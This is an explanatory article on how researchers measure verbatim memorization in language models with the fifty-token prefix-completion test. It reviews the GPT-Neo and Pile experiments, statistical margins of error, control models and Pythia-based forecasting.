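# Measuring verbatim memorization in language models by prefix completion and exact fifty-token match

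## How the prefix-completion test works

A prefix-completion test measures whether a language model can reproduce its training text word for word. The tester takes a passage from the training data, gives the model an opening stretch (the prefix), and checks whether the model's output is identical to the stretch that follows (the suffix), usually fifty tokens long. Many papers call this procedure discoverable extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common way to assess memorization in large language models. Here, memorization means that training has encoded a specific passage in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so strongly that the model gives that passage a very high probability.

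### Tokens, training and greedy decoding

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a whole word but sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Mary had a little", for example, it should give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, even though "the" is far more common in English.

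Developers train the model on a large collection of documents, the training set. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in those documents. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the ideal solution to this task, taken literally, is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. On average, large models predict their training text only slightly better than text outside the training set. This average can hide memorized passages, though many people concluded from it that the models did not memorize. The prefix-completion test therefore checks passages one by one.

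To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. The same prompt therefore always produces the same output, so the test needs only one run per prompt.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable continuation as a whole. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the most probable next token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding selects A and produces a pair with probability 0.30, even though the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36.

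### Why it matters whether a model can repeat its training text

The first concern about memorization was privacy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to output one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already on the public web, but the person had posted them as contact information for a software project, and the model could produce them in unrelated contexts. A model trained on private messages could reveal information that was never public.

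Memorization later became a copyright issue, because a model that can recite pages of a novel raises the question of whether its developers have copied the novel. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, call the test the standard metric in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models. They also observe that litigants now frequently cite the scientific papers on memorization.

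Memorization can also distort benchmark scores, which are supposed to show how a model handles new material. If the test material is also in the training set, the score partly reflects memory. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) looked for this overlap in two widely used collections of web text. They found that 4.6% of the test examples in one collection and 14.4% in the other had a near-duplicate in the training portion. They also compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, for an existing model, Transformer-XL. Its perplexity was 10.1 on test passages with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on those without.

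### The procedure, step by step

The usual form of the test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The test requires access to the training data and runs as follows.

1. Draw a sequence of tokens from the training set. Testing every sequence is rarely practical: the 2022 team estimated that a full pass over an 800-gigabyte training set would take more than thirty years on one graphics processor. They drew samples of roughly 50,000 sequences instead, which took a few hours.
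2. Split the sequence. If it has ℓ tokens, the last fifty are the suffix and the ℓ − 50 tokens before them are the prefix. A 100-token sequence gives a prefix of fifty tokens, a 500-token sequence a prefix of 450.
3. Give the prefix, and nothing else, to a base model, meaning one that has been through next-token training but no further training as a chat assistant. An assistant might treat the prefix as a request and reply to it.
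4. Generate fifty tokens by greedy decoding.
5. Compare the output with the suffix, token by token. All fifty must agree. A continuation with 49 correct tokens and one stray comma fails.
6. Repeat for every sequence in the sample and count the matches.

In the definition behind the test, a string s is *extractable with k tokens of context* from a model f if some string p of k tokens directly precedes s in f's training data, and f produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

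Requiring p to be the original prefix from the training data excludes prompts that simply tell the model what to repeat. An earlier definition, from 2020, allowed any prompt, and the paper that introduced it acknowledged that a model told to repeat a sentence will often do so, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. The requirement still allows a prefix that happens to contain the answer, as when a web page prints the same notice twice.

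Any result should also be reported with the prefix length k, because a longer prefix gives the model more context and usually produces more matches. A passage that doesn't produce a match with a prefix of fifty tokens may produce one with 200.

A failed test is only weak evidence that a model has not memorized a string. Under the definition, a string counts as memorized if some k-token prefix makes the model produce it, but the test tries only the prefix that the tester drew. Two training documents may also share a prefix and then diverge. If the tester drew one and the model completes the other, the test records a failure even though the output is training text. Near misses count as failures too, because the test requires an exact match. Greedy decoding could also cause undercounting, since it can miss the most probable continuation overall. Beam search comes closer to finding it by tracking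 many candidates at once. In the 2022 experiments, switching to beam search with 100 candidates raised the match rate by just under two percentage points on average. Greedy decoding therefore misses few of these matches, and it takes much less computation. However, it does not measure what happens when users sample from a model at random. The relevant quantity there is the suffix probability, the chance that a sampled output equals the suffix.

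Some other definitions of memorization compare models trained with and without a given example. This requires training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for large ones. Prefix completion needs only one model, one prompt per sequence and a string comparison. It is probably popular more for this simplicity than for any theoretical merit.

### The extraction rate and its margin of error

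The result of the test is a fraction:

extraction rate = number of sequences whose suffix the model reproduces ÷ number of sequences tested

Take an invented case. A tester draws 50,000 sequences at random and finds 500 exact matches, so the extraction rate is 1%. Another draw of 50,000 would have given a slightly different count. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation for yes-or-no scores. With an observed rate r and n independent sequences, the standard error is

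SE = √( r(1 − r) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval runs from r − 1.96 × SE to r + 1.96 × SE. Here the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 50,000), or about 0.045 percentage points, and the interval is about 0.91% to 1.09%. Greedy decoding adds no randomness of its own, so the interval covers only the luck of the draw. It has no bearing on what a different prefix length or a looser matching rule would have given.

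Testers often group sequences into repetition buckets by how many times they occur in the training data. A bucket may hold only a few hundred sequences, and some buckets produce no matches. The formula is useless for those buckets because r = 0 makes the standard error zero, even though a few hundred failures can't establish the rate with certainty.

If the true rate is r, the chance that none of 500 independent sequences match is (1 − r)^500. This chance is about 5% at r = 0.6%, so zero matches in 500 rule out rates above about 0.6% at the 95% level. Dividing three by the sample size gives the same answer. Papers that report a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions, will show an upper limit nearer 0.74% for the same data, because that method allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

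If the true memorization rate were 0.1%, a bucket of 500 sequences would still have no matches about 61% of the time. A null result in a small bucket therefore doesn't rule out that the model has memorized one sequence in a thousand, which in a large training set is a great deal of text.

All of this assumes that the sequences are independent, which is often untrue of training data. If a tester slides a 100-token window along a page one token at a time, neighbouring windows share 99 tokens, and a model that completes one will probably complete the next. A thousand such windows may provide little more information than a few separate passages. The same problem arises with sequences from one document, or from a thousand files that open with the same software licence.

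Miller recommends clustered standard errors for data of this kind. The method adds a term for every pair of items in the same group, which widens the interval when their scores rise and fall together. If the scores within each group always agree, each group counts as a single observation. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered error was just over three times the naive one. If clustering tripled the standard error for the invented sample, its interval would widen to roughly 0.74% to 1.26%.

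A study of a single document can instead test the whole text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues score every overlapping window of a book, so there is no sampling error to estimate. The result does not support conclusions about other books.

### Where the test came from

An early form of the prefix-completion test used a planted secret. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018, presented at a security conference in 2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they entered "My social security number is 078-", greedy search produced the remaining digits, a suffix of a few characters.

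Their main instrument was a different one, the exposure score. They planted a random nine-digit number after the words "The random number is", computed how probable the trained model made each of the billion numbers that could have stood there, and noted the rank of the planted one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With a billion candidates, rank 1 gives an exposure of about 30 and rank 1,000 about 20. The planted number, 281265017, had rank 1, but the model's most probable first digit after the bare prompt was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed it. Exposure can therefore detect memorization that a completion test misses. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of codes planted in fine-tuning data, still uses exposure but measures recovery of the codes separately because the two measures can disagree. Exposure also requires a list of equally plausible alternatives,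 which an ordinary paragraph from a web page doesn't have.

In their 2020 work on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues looked for real memorized text instead of planted secrets. They generated 600,000 samples, most of them from no prompt or from a few words of web text, ranked them by several measures of suspiciously high probability, and inspected 1,800. OpenAI searched the training data for them, and they confirmed 604 memorized examples. This showed that large models memorize, but not how much, because such a search finds only what the model happens to produce. The 2022 team later calculated that these some 600 examples gave a lower bound of 0.00000015% of GPT-2's training set. They instead started from the training text and asked the model to complete it.

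In 2021, Lee and colleagues studied how repeated text in a training set affects a language model. They trained one model on a standard web collection and others on two deduplicated versions of it. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, and counted a token as memorized if it was part of a fifty-token string that also appeared in the training data. After one pass through the data, the share of memorized tokens was 1.9% for the model trained on the original collection, and 0.19% and 0.14% for the models trained on the deduplicated versions. They also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents, but in that test they accepted close matches as well as exact ones.

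### Why fifty tokens

Lee and colleagues had to decide how long a shared string must be before it counts as a duplicate. Strings of fewer than ten tokens recur all the time in any large collection, and the curve of repeated strings bends at about that length. They read through matches of 25 tokens, found no false positives, and doubled the length to 50 tokens for safety.

The 2022 paper gives the simpler reason that a model is unlikely to reproduce fifty tokens exactly by chance. In the training set that Carlini and colleagues used, fifty tokens averaged 127 characters or 25 words, well over the length of a typical English sentence.

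Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows how often a good model can correctly continue fifty tokens of text that was not in its training data. The inspection of 25-token matches looked at strings that two documents share, and it shows only that one document (or a common source) was copied. Researchers properly measured how often models can continue unseen text only later, and short suffixes proved unreliable as evidence of memorization.

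Requiring a longer match should help rule out lucky guesses. If a model guesses each next token correctly nine times in ten, and the guesses are independent, it gets ten in a row about 35% of the time and fifty in a row about 0.5% of the time. Fifty tokens is therefore a strong filter for ordinary prose. It is weaker for a list of consecutive numbers or a repeated phrase, because the guesses are not independent and a model that has picked up the pattern can continue it for fifty tokens almost as easily as for ten.

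## GPT-Neo and the Pile: the experiment that set the standard

The fifty-token test became standard through one set of experiments on GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested about 500,000 sequences from GPT-Neo's training data. They found that the extraction rate rises with model size, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and prefix length. They presented the work in 2023 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

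The team could run the test because EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-Neo, had published the training data. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes this data as 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources, including web pages, biomedical papers, books, program code, court opinions and patents. GPT-Neo came in four sizes, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The 6-billion-parameter model, also known as GPT-J, was then the largest language model that anyone could download.

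### Counting copies in 800 gigabytes

To study repetition, the team had to count how often each test sequence occurs in the Pile. They used a suffix array, a data structure that Lee and colleagues had applied to training data a year earlier. "Suffix" has a different meaning here. It refers to all the text from a given position to the end. The array lists these positions in alphabetical order of the text that starts at each one.

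Lee and colleagues illustrate the suffix array with the word "banana". In alphabetical order, its suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Two neighbouring entries, "ana" and "anana", begin with "ana", so that string occurs twice in the word. Likewise, a 100-token sequence that occurs forty times in the Pile appears at the start of forty consecutive entries, and a single scan of the array finds every such run.

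The count covers exact copies only. A software licence that appears in thousands of files counts as several different sequences if the files use different comment symbols at the start of each line. The count may also differ from the number of times the model was trained on a text. EleutherAI gave extra weight to sources it considered better, so one pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times and the biomedical papers twice. Carlini and colleagues give the dataset's size as 825 GB, its size before this repetition. If they counted copies in that version, a sequence with two copies, both in Wikipedia, appeared six times per pass.

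### A uniform sample and a balanced one

The experiments used two samples. The first is a uniform sample of 100,000 sequences, with lengths of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens, in which every sequence in the dataset had the same chance of selection. It can be used to estimate how much of the Pile a model can reproduce.

A random sample is much less useful for studying repetition, because heavily repeated text is rare. In C4, another large collection of web pages, Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million clusters of near-duplicates with two members and only 280 with more than 5,000. A random sample of 50,000 sequences would contain very few from the largest clusters.

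For most of their results, Carlini and colleagues therefore used a sample balanced by length and by number of copies. For each length from 50 to 500 tokens, in steps of fifty, and for each whole number n, they drew 1,000 sequences that occur between

2^(n/4) and 2^((n+1)/4) times

in the training data. The upper limit of each repetition bucket is about 19% above the lower one. At n = 38, for example, the bucket covers sequences with 724 to 861 copies. They continued until they reached a bucket with fewer than 1,000 sequences to draw from. This gave roughly 50,000 sequences per length. With 1,000 sequences in a bucket, the standard error of its extraction rate is never more than 1.6 percentage points, so the buckets can be compared with some confidence.

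The balanced sample shows how the extraction rate changes with repetition, and it allows a fair comparison between models on the same sequences. However, its average is not the rate for the dataset. If bucket b makes up a share w_b of the dataset and has an extraction rate r_b, then

rate for the dataset = Σ w_b × r_b

whereas the balanced average gives each bucket the same weight. Take an invented dataset in which 99% of sequences occur once and 1% occur a hundred times, with extraction rates of 1% and 50%. The rate for the dataset is 1.49%, but a sample with equal numbers from each bucket gives 25.5%.

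GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model, reproduced 65% of suffixes in the balanced sample when given a 450-token prefix. In the uniform sample, it reproduced only about 7%, even with a 950-token prefix. Quoting 65% as the share of the Pile that GPT-J has memorized therefore overstates it by a factor of about nine.

### Larger models

On average over the balanced sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the extraction rate by 19 percentage points, or about 5.7 points per doubling. The relationship is almost perfectly linear in the logarithm of size (R² = 99.8%), though four models provide only a weak test of linearity. The trend must also level off eventually, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, because no rate can exceed 100%. The rate would reach that limit at about two trillion parameters if it kept rising at the same slope from the 40% they measured at 1.3 billion.

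According to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), the training data differs slightly between the GPT-Neo models, so comparing them does not perfectly isolate the effect of size.

Larger models do not simply add new sequences to those that smaller ones reproduce. In a comparison with fifty-token prefixes, each model reproduced some sequences that the largest one did not:

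| Model size | Sequences reproduced | Of these, not reproduced by the 6-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4,812 | 293 |
| 1.3 billion | 10,391 | 1,001 |
| 2.7 billion | 12,148 | 1,426 |
| 6 billion | 14,792 | – |

One of the 293 is a conference announcement that a web page had cut off in the middle of "United Kingdom". The smallest model reproduced the fragment "Kingdo" and continued correctly. The two largest models wrote "Kingdom", so they failed the test. Some of the large models' failures are such corrections, and an exact-match test can't distinguish them from failures to memorize the text.

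Developers who run the same test on their own models don't always find such a strong effect of size. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google tested its open models with fifty-token prefixes and suffixes, on text sampled evenly across its training corpora. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized less than the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, which differed only marginally. Google did not oversample repeated text, which makes its result easier to reconcile with the GPT-Neo experiment. In the uniform sample from the Pile, with 950-token prefixes, the rate rose only from 4% to nearly 7% between the smallest GPT-Neo model and the largest.

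### More copies

The extraction rate also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 to 900 copies. Model output seldom matched sequences with only a few copies. At 100 copies, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of suffixes given 150 tokens of context.

The largest model completed even some sequences with only two or three copies in the Pile. Many of these follow a simple pattern, such as a list of program names with rising numbers. Another begins with a notice from the Boston Consulting Group's website and ends with a standard statement on equal opportunity in hiring. The whole sequence has three copies in the Pile, but the wording of its suffix must be far more common. A low count for a sequence therefore doesn't guarantee that its last fifty tokens are rare.

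The model failed even on some sequences with more than 5,000 copies. Many of these failures involved only trivial differences, such as the comment symbols in a licence. One failure was on a text about renting rubbish containers, which appears in the Pile in a surprising number of slightly different versions. Given its prefix, the model wrote a similar list of questions for customers, worded differently.

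In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024) repeated the experiment with duplicates they added themselves. They took about 500,000 web documents from a deduplicated collection and copied some of them so that 280 occurred twice, another 280 three times, and so on up to thirty times. They then trained two small GPT-Neo models on this data for one pass. With 150-token prefixes and greedy decoding, the larger model reproduced 43% of the repeated documents and the smaller one 40%.

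More copies again produced more matches, but the rise was much more abrupt than in the Pile. Borec and colleagues tracked the rise in detail in runs that sampled from each model's most probable tokens. The smaller model's rate stayed below 2% up to 12 copies, doubled to about 4% at 13, reached 9% at 14 and was close to 70% at 20. This was further training on a small dataset, so the numbers of copies don't carry over to the Pile, but the shape of the curve may. A smooth line for half a million varied sequences could be an average over many steep curves with different thresholds.

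### Longer prefixes

Carlini and colleagues found that the largest model completed 33% of sequences when given a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. The percentage again rose linearly with the logarithm of the prefix length, by about ten points per doubling. They called this the discoverability phenomenon, because some memorized text comes out only when the prompt includes enough of the text before it.

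In their main design, a longer prefix always came from a longer sequence, and longer sequences might have been easier to memorize. To check, they took sequences of 100 to 500 tokens with the same number of copies and tried prefixes of different lengths on each. At each prefix length, memorization rates were nearly the same for all sequence lengths, so the difference came from the length of the prefix. The later experiment with Project Gutenberg excerpts tests a separate variable, the prefix's position within the model's context window.

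The finding is partly reassuring, because someone who needs 450 tokens of a document to extract the next fifty must already have most of it. But it also makes auditing harder, because a test with short prefixes will miss memorized text. Carlini and colleagues concluded that auditors will probably have to prompt with actual training data, since no known method finds the missed text without it.

Some of the increase, however, occurs because more context makes any text easier to predict, whether or not the model has memorized it. In the uniform sample, GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Pile, was nearly twice as accurate on sequences of 1,000 tokens as on sequences of 100. The trained model's rising curve alone therefore overstates how much additional memorization the longer prefixes reveal.

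More recently, *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured suffix probabilities for 50,000 passages from the Pile's web pages, in versions of Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2 with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all three models, the probabilities again rose as the prefix grew from 32 to 64 and 128 tokens. This study also had no comparison group of unseen text, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from memorization. Longer prefixes did make the result more stable. When Satvaty and colleagues placed a related or unrelated document before the prefix, as a search-assisted chatbot would, fewer sequences crossed the extraction threshold in either direction if the prefix was long.

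A long enough prefix can't extract just any text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that, in tests on books, a longer prefix raises the probability of the suffix where the model has memorized the text, but doesn't usually push the probability of every suffix towards 100%.

### GPT-2 as a control

A good language model might complete some sequences from the Pile without having seen them. To estimate how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on WebText, a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the balanced sample, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

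Larger GPT-Neo models completed more sequences, but GPT-2's completion rates hardly grew with model size. Carlini and colleagues therefore attributed the rise in GPT-Neo to memorization, since a general improvement in predicting text should have raised GPT-2's rates in the same way.

The 6% includes some memorization as well as guesswork, as examples of GPT-2's completions show. Two of them, a price list that goes up in steps of ten dollars and a series of numbered constants in program code, follow patterns that a model can continue without having seen the text. Others include President Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex, a block of links from the *Guardian*'s data pages, the copyright notice of a political website and a standard paragraph from a newsletter for cannabis investors. No model could guess fifty tokens of these, so GPT-2 had almost certainly memorized them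 from its own training data.

The two collections are likely to overlap because both contain popular web pages. OpenWebText2, which makes up about 10% of the Pile by weight, also imitates the way OpenAI selected pages for WebText. Famous speeches and standard notices appear in many places online. GPT-2's score therefore overstates how much of the sample is predictable without memorization.

Comparing against GPT-2 can also make text look less predictable than it is. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3 performed poorly on many parts of the Pile, such as academic writing. The Pile also contains a lot of program code, mathematical papers and legal opinions. A model that has read millions of other code files will continue a new one better than GPT-2 even if it has memorized nothing from that file, so the comparison counts general skill as memorization.

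These two errors bias the result in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the experiment which is larger. This probably matters little for the balanced sample, where the difference is 34 percentage points. It matters more where the rates are low. On sequences of 1,000 tokens in the uniform sample, GPT-J completed nearly 7% and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, about 2%. From the uniform sample as a whole, Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J can reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 XL can't. With a sample this large, chance error is a small fraction of a percentage point, so the main uncertainty comes from the choice of control.

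One percent of the Pile is about eight gigabytes of text. A uniform sample of that size contains less distinct text, because it can include many copies of the same passage. A notice with 500 copies in the Pile appears in the sample, on average, 500 times as often as a paragraph that occurs once.

A better control would be an otherwise identical model trained without the test sequences, but this requires training a second model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) point out in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* that less demanding substitutes, trained on a different mix of text, are hard to make accurate. Later experimenters avoided the problem by planting texts in the training data and holding out similar ones as a control.

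Tiwari and colleagues propose a control that needs only the model under test. They compare the probability of a suffix after its own prefix, P(s | p), with its average probability after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data, which estimates P(s). If the ratio

P(s | p) / P(s)

is low, the suffix is common text that the model tends to produce anyway. They applied the test to sequences that counted as extractable from OPT and Llama, two model families from Meta. Between 55% and 90% fell below their threshold. The share of common text generally rose with model size, which suggests that some of the effect of size comes from better general prediction after all.

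This is a serious objection to the usual interpretation, but the top of that range doesn't apply to the fifty-token test. The 90% figure is for four-token suffixes, all of them names such as "United States of America". For fifty-token suffixes, the criterion was a probability above 1 in 10,000, and many suffixes that meet it would fail under greedy decoding. The cut-off between common and memorized text is also a judgement, since they set it at the average ratio for suffixes they considered easy to predict. Even so, they classed as common about 40% of the extractable sequences in a set of 1,000 that each occur only once in the Pile. The number of sequences above the threshold still increased with model size and prefix length, so the original trends hold in a weaker form.

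### Other ways to count a match

Carlini and colleagues also checked how far their results depended on greedy decoding and on the requirement that the output equal one particular suffix.

The decoding method made little difference. Beam search never added more than 5.6 percentage points over greedy decoding, and the two produced the same output 45% of the time. Greedy decoding has remained the dominant choice in extraction studies, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024).

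Which suffixes counted as a match mattered much more. When a prefix has several continuations in the training data, the standard test accepts only one. The team also tried accepting any output that followed the prefix anywhere in the Pile. For sequences with 100 copies, this raised the rate from 15.8% to 32.6%. The largest difference, 28.4 percentage points, came at 2,200 copies. Both rates depend on the model and the prefix length, so the gap between them is more informative than either rate alone.

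In this comparison, the standard test missed about half of the training text that the model reproduced at 100 copies. This is because heavily repeated material includes licences and website notices that exist in many versions, and the test does not count a memorized licence when the model outputs the wrong version. Cooper and colleagues later found a few similar cases in single books, where the output closely matched a different passage of the same book.

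Searching all the training data for each output is a better way to measure how much training text a model emits. But Carlini and colleagues kept the simple comparison for their main results, because a full search means looking up hundreds of thousands of outputs in 800 gigabytes of text, and they preferred a test that others could repeat. Most researchers since have also used the simple comparison. Their rates for heavily repeated text are probably too low, because this comparison misses outputs that match text elsewhere in the training data.

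### Where the trends broke down

The team also tested T5, a Google model family with up to 11 billion parameters, to see whether the results held for other models. T5 models learn to fill in blanks rather than continue a prefix, so the team removed a random 15% of the tokens from each sequence and counted a match if the model restored all of them. For a 200-token sequence, the model had to restore 30 tokens using the other 170 as context.

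Larger T5 models again did better, but their rates were far lower than GPT-Neo's. The 3-billion-parameter T5 restored 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this was because training removes different tokens each time a text is repeated, so the model never sees exactly the same training example twice, but they said they had no evidence for this.

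The effect of repetition was much less regular. Sequences that occur 138 to 158 times in C4, T5's training data, matched more often than sequences that occur 159 to 196 times. Sampling error does not explain the difference, because even with a margin of three standard deviations on each rate, the less repeated group matched at least 6.2% of the time and the other at most 5.1%. When the team read the sequences, they found that most in the less repeated group were largely whitespace, which is easy to predict.

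The smooth curves for GPT-Neo make it easy to overlook that the number of copies is not assigned at random. Text with 150 copies on the web is more likely than text with two to be a template, a legal notice or filler. When the extraction rate rises from one repetition bucket to the next, the cause may be the additional copies, or the text may be easier to complete. Natural data can't fully separate these two effects, however large the sample.

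Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of repetition more directly with three 1.5-billion-parameter models that Lee and colleagues had trained, one on C4 and two on deduplicated versions of it. They grouped sequences by their number of copies in the original C4. Of the sequences with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained on the original reproduced 3.6%, while the model trained without repeated fifty-token strings reproduced 1.2%. Both models were tested on the same sequences, so differences in the kind of text can't explain the gap. This is the best evidence in the paper that removing copies reduces memorization.

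The benefit of deduplication disappeared for sequences with more than about 100 copies, and extraction rates jumped for those with 408 or more. The team's explanation was that deduplication at this scale is always incomplete. Lee and colleagues had found an example in C4, an advertisement for flights that recurs with different cities, months and countries filled in. If some detail changes every few words, two versions may never share fifty consecutive tokens, so a filter for exact repeats keeps both. A filter for similar documents misses a standard paragraph that appears in hundreds of otherwise different pages. In both cases, the model can still learn the repeated wording.

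OPT, which Meta released in 2022, is the hardest case to interpret. Its extraction rates were low, and Carlini and colleagues could not establish why. Several features of its training data could explain the low rates. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they used only some parts of the Pile, which come to about 355 of its 825 GiB by Gao and colleagues' figures. They left out GitHub, the source of much of the code and many of the licences that GPT-Neo models of every size reproduced. They removed near-duplicate documents, which they said were particularly common in the Pile. They also changed the spacing of the text, which by itself could make an exact match fail.

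If the test sequences came from the Pile as EleutherAI published it, many of them were never in OPT's training data, and others were there in a slightly different form. OPT's low rates would then reflect the choice of test sequences as well as deduplication, and they couldn't be compared directly with GPT-Neo's.

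## Pythia: shorter matches, partial scores and kinds of memorized text

In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all the models on the Pile in the same order and published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can therefore compare large and small models, or early and late stages of one model, without the differences in training data that complicate the GPT-Neo results.

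In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Stella Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test whether a developer can predict what a large model will memorize before training it. They needed results for individual sequences, so they tested all of the roughly 146 million training sequences, each about 2,050 tokens long, instead of a sample. For each one, they gave the model the first 32 tokens, generated 32 more by greedy decoding, and compared these with the next 32 tokens of the sequence.

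They kept the test short to save computation. Running a model over a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so testing the complete data at seven checkpoints would have taken more than twice as much as the training itself.

The 12-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.62% of the suffixes, or about 2.4 million. This figure has no sampling error, but the test covered only the first 64 tokens of each sequence, about 3% of the training text. Models trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile had slightly lower rates. Their training made one and a half passes through that smaller copy, which may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication.

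Biderman and colleagues published the list of matched sequences, and many later studies have used it instead of running the test again.

### Scoring partial matches

The team also recorded how close each attempt came. Their memorization score compares the output with the suffix position by position:

score = number of positions with the same token ÷ number of tokens in the suffix

A score of 1 is an exact match, and only those sequences counted as memorized.

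In an invented example where each word is one token, the prefix is "The museum opens at" and the suffix is "nine and closes at six every day except public holidays". If the model writes "ten" instead of "nine" and gets everything else right, nine of the ten tokens match and the score is 0.9. The sequence still fails the exact-match test, as it would if no tokens matched.

A small error can also lower the score sharply. If the model writes "nine and then closes at six every day except public", the extra word "then" shifts every later word by one place, so only the first two words match and the score is 0.2. Edit distance, which some later researchers use, would count the extra word as a single insertion.

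The scores of the largest model spiked sharply at exactly 1. Biderman and colleagues had expected high scores to become steadily rarer, as they would if the model had a fixed chance of getting each additional token right. They concluded from the spike that a typical match would continue well beyond 32 tokens.

A partial score means little without a baseline, because a model predicts many tokens correctly even in text it has not memorized. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a Pythia model predicted 98% of the tokens in a set of memorized passages and 35% in matched controls. That test supplied the correct preceding text at every position, so a wrong prediction did not affect later ones. Of the 30 sequences, 28 came from GitHub, so the baseline for ordinary prose may be different.

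The term "memorization score" has no fixed meaning either. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored about 10,000 sequences from the Pythia list by the fraction of the suffix's two-token strings that appeared anywhere in the output. They called a sequence memorized if more than half did. When they corrupted the prefixes, scores fell by 0.6 for memorized sequences and by only 0.01 for the others, though the others' scores were already low. In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use an edit distance as the score, so a high score means that the output is unlike the training text.

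### From 32 tokens to fifty

The usual fifty-token test uses a longer prefix and a longer suffix than the Pythia test. With the same prefix, any sequence that matches for fifty tokens also matches for 32, so lengthening the suffix alone can reduce the count but not increase it. A longer prefix usually increases the count, so changing both could raise or lower it.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) tested GPT-2 XL on OpenWebText, using prefixes and suffixes of equal length. The model reproduced 5,590 sequences at 16 tokens, 5,540 at 32 and 4,800 at 50. Going from 32 to 50 tokens therefore reduced the number of matches by 13%. This percentage can't be applied to other models, because the reduction depends on how long their matches are.

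Shorter suffixes also make lucky matches more likely. If a model guesses each token independently and is right nine times in ten, its chance of a full match is 0.5% at fifty tokens and about 3.4% at 32. The problem is much worse at ten tokens, where Cooper and colleagues found that one recent model reproduced suffixes from outside its training data about 24% as often as suffixes from inside it. Biderman and colleagues did not test unseen text, so we don't know how many of their 2.4 million matches a model could have produced without memorizing the sequence.

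Pythia's 1.62% was measured with 32-token prefixes and GPT-J's 7% in the uniform sample with 950-token prefixes, so the two rates are not evidence that GPT-J memorized four times as much.

### Forecasting from small models and early checkpoints

The forecasting experiment assumes a developer whose training data includes passages that the finished model must not memorize, such as personal details that a filter missed. The developer could train a small model first, see which of these passages it reproduces, and treat the result as a warning about the finished model.

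Two statistics describe how good the warning is. *Precision* is the share of sequences memorized by the small model that the large one also memorizes. *Recall* is the share of sequences memorized by the large model that the small one had already memorized. With Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model as the target, the results were:

| Model used for the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.956 | 0.197 |
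| 410 million | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.884 | 0.795 |

If the smallest model reproduces a sequence, the largest will therefore almost certainly reproduce it too, but if the smallest model fails to reproduce it, that is little evidence that the largest will also fail. If the largest model were to memorize 1,000 sensitive passages, then at the average recall the smallest model would reveal only 197 of them, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter model would miss 205.

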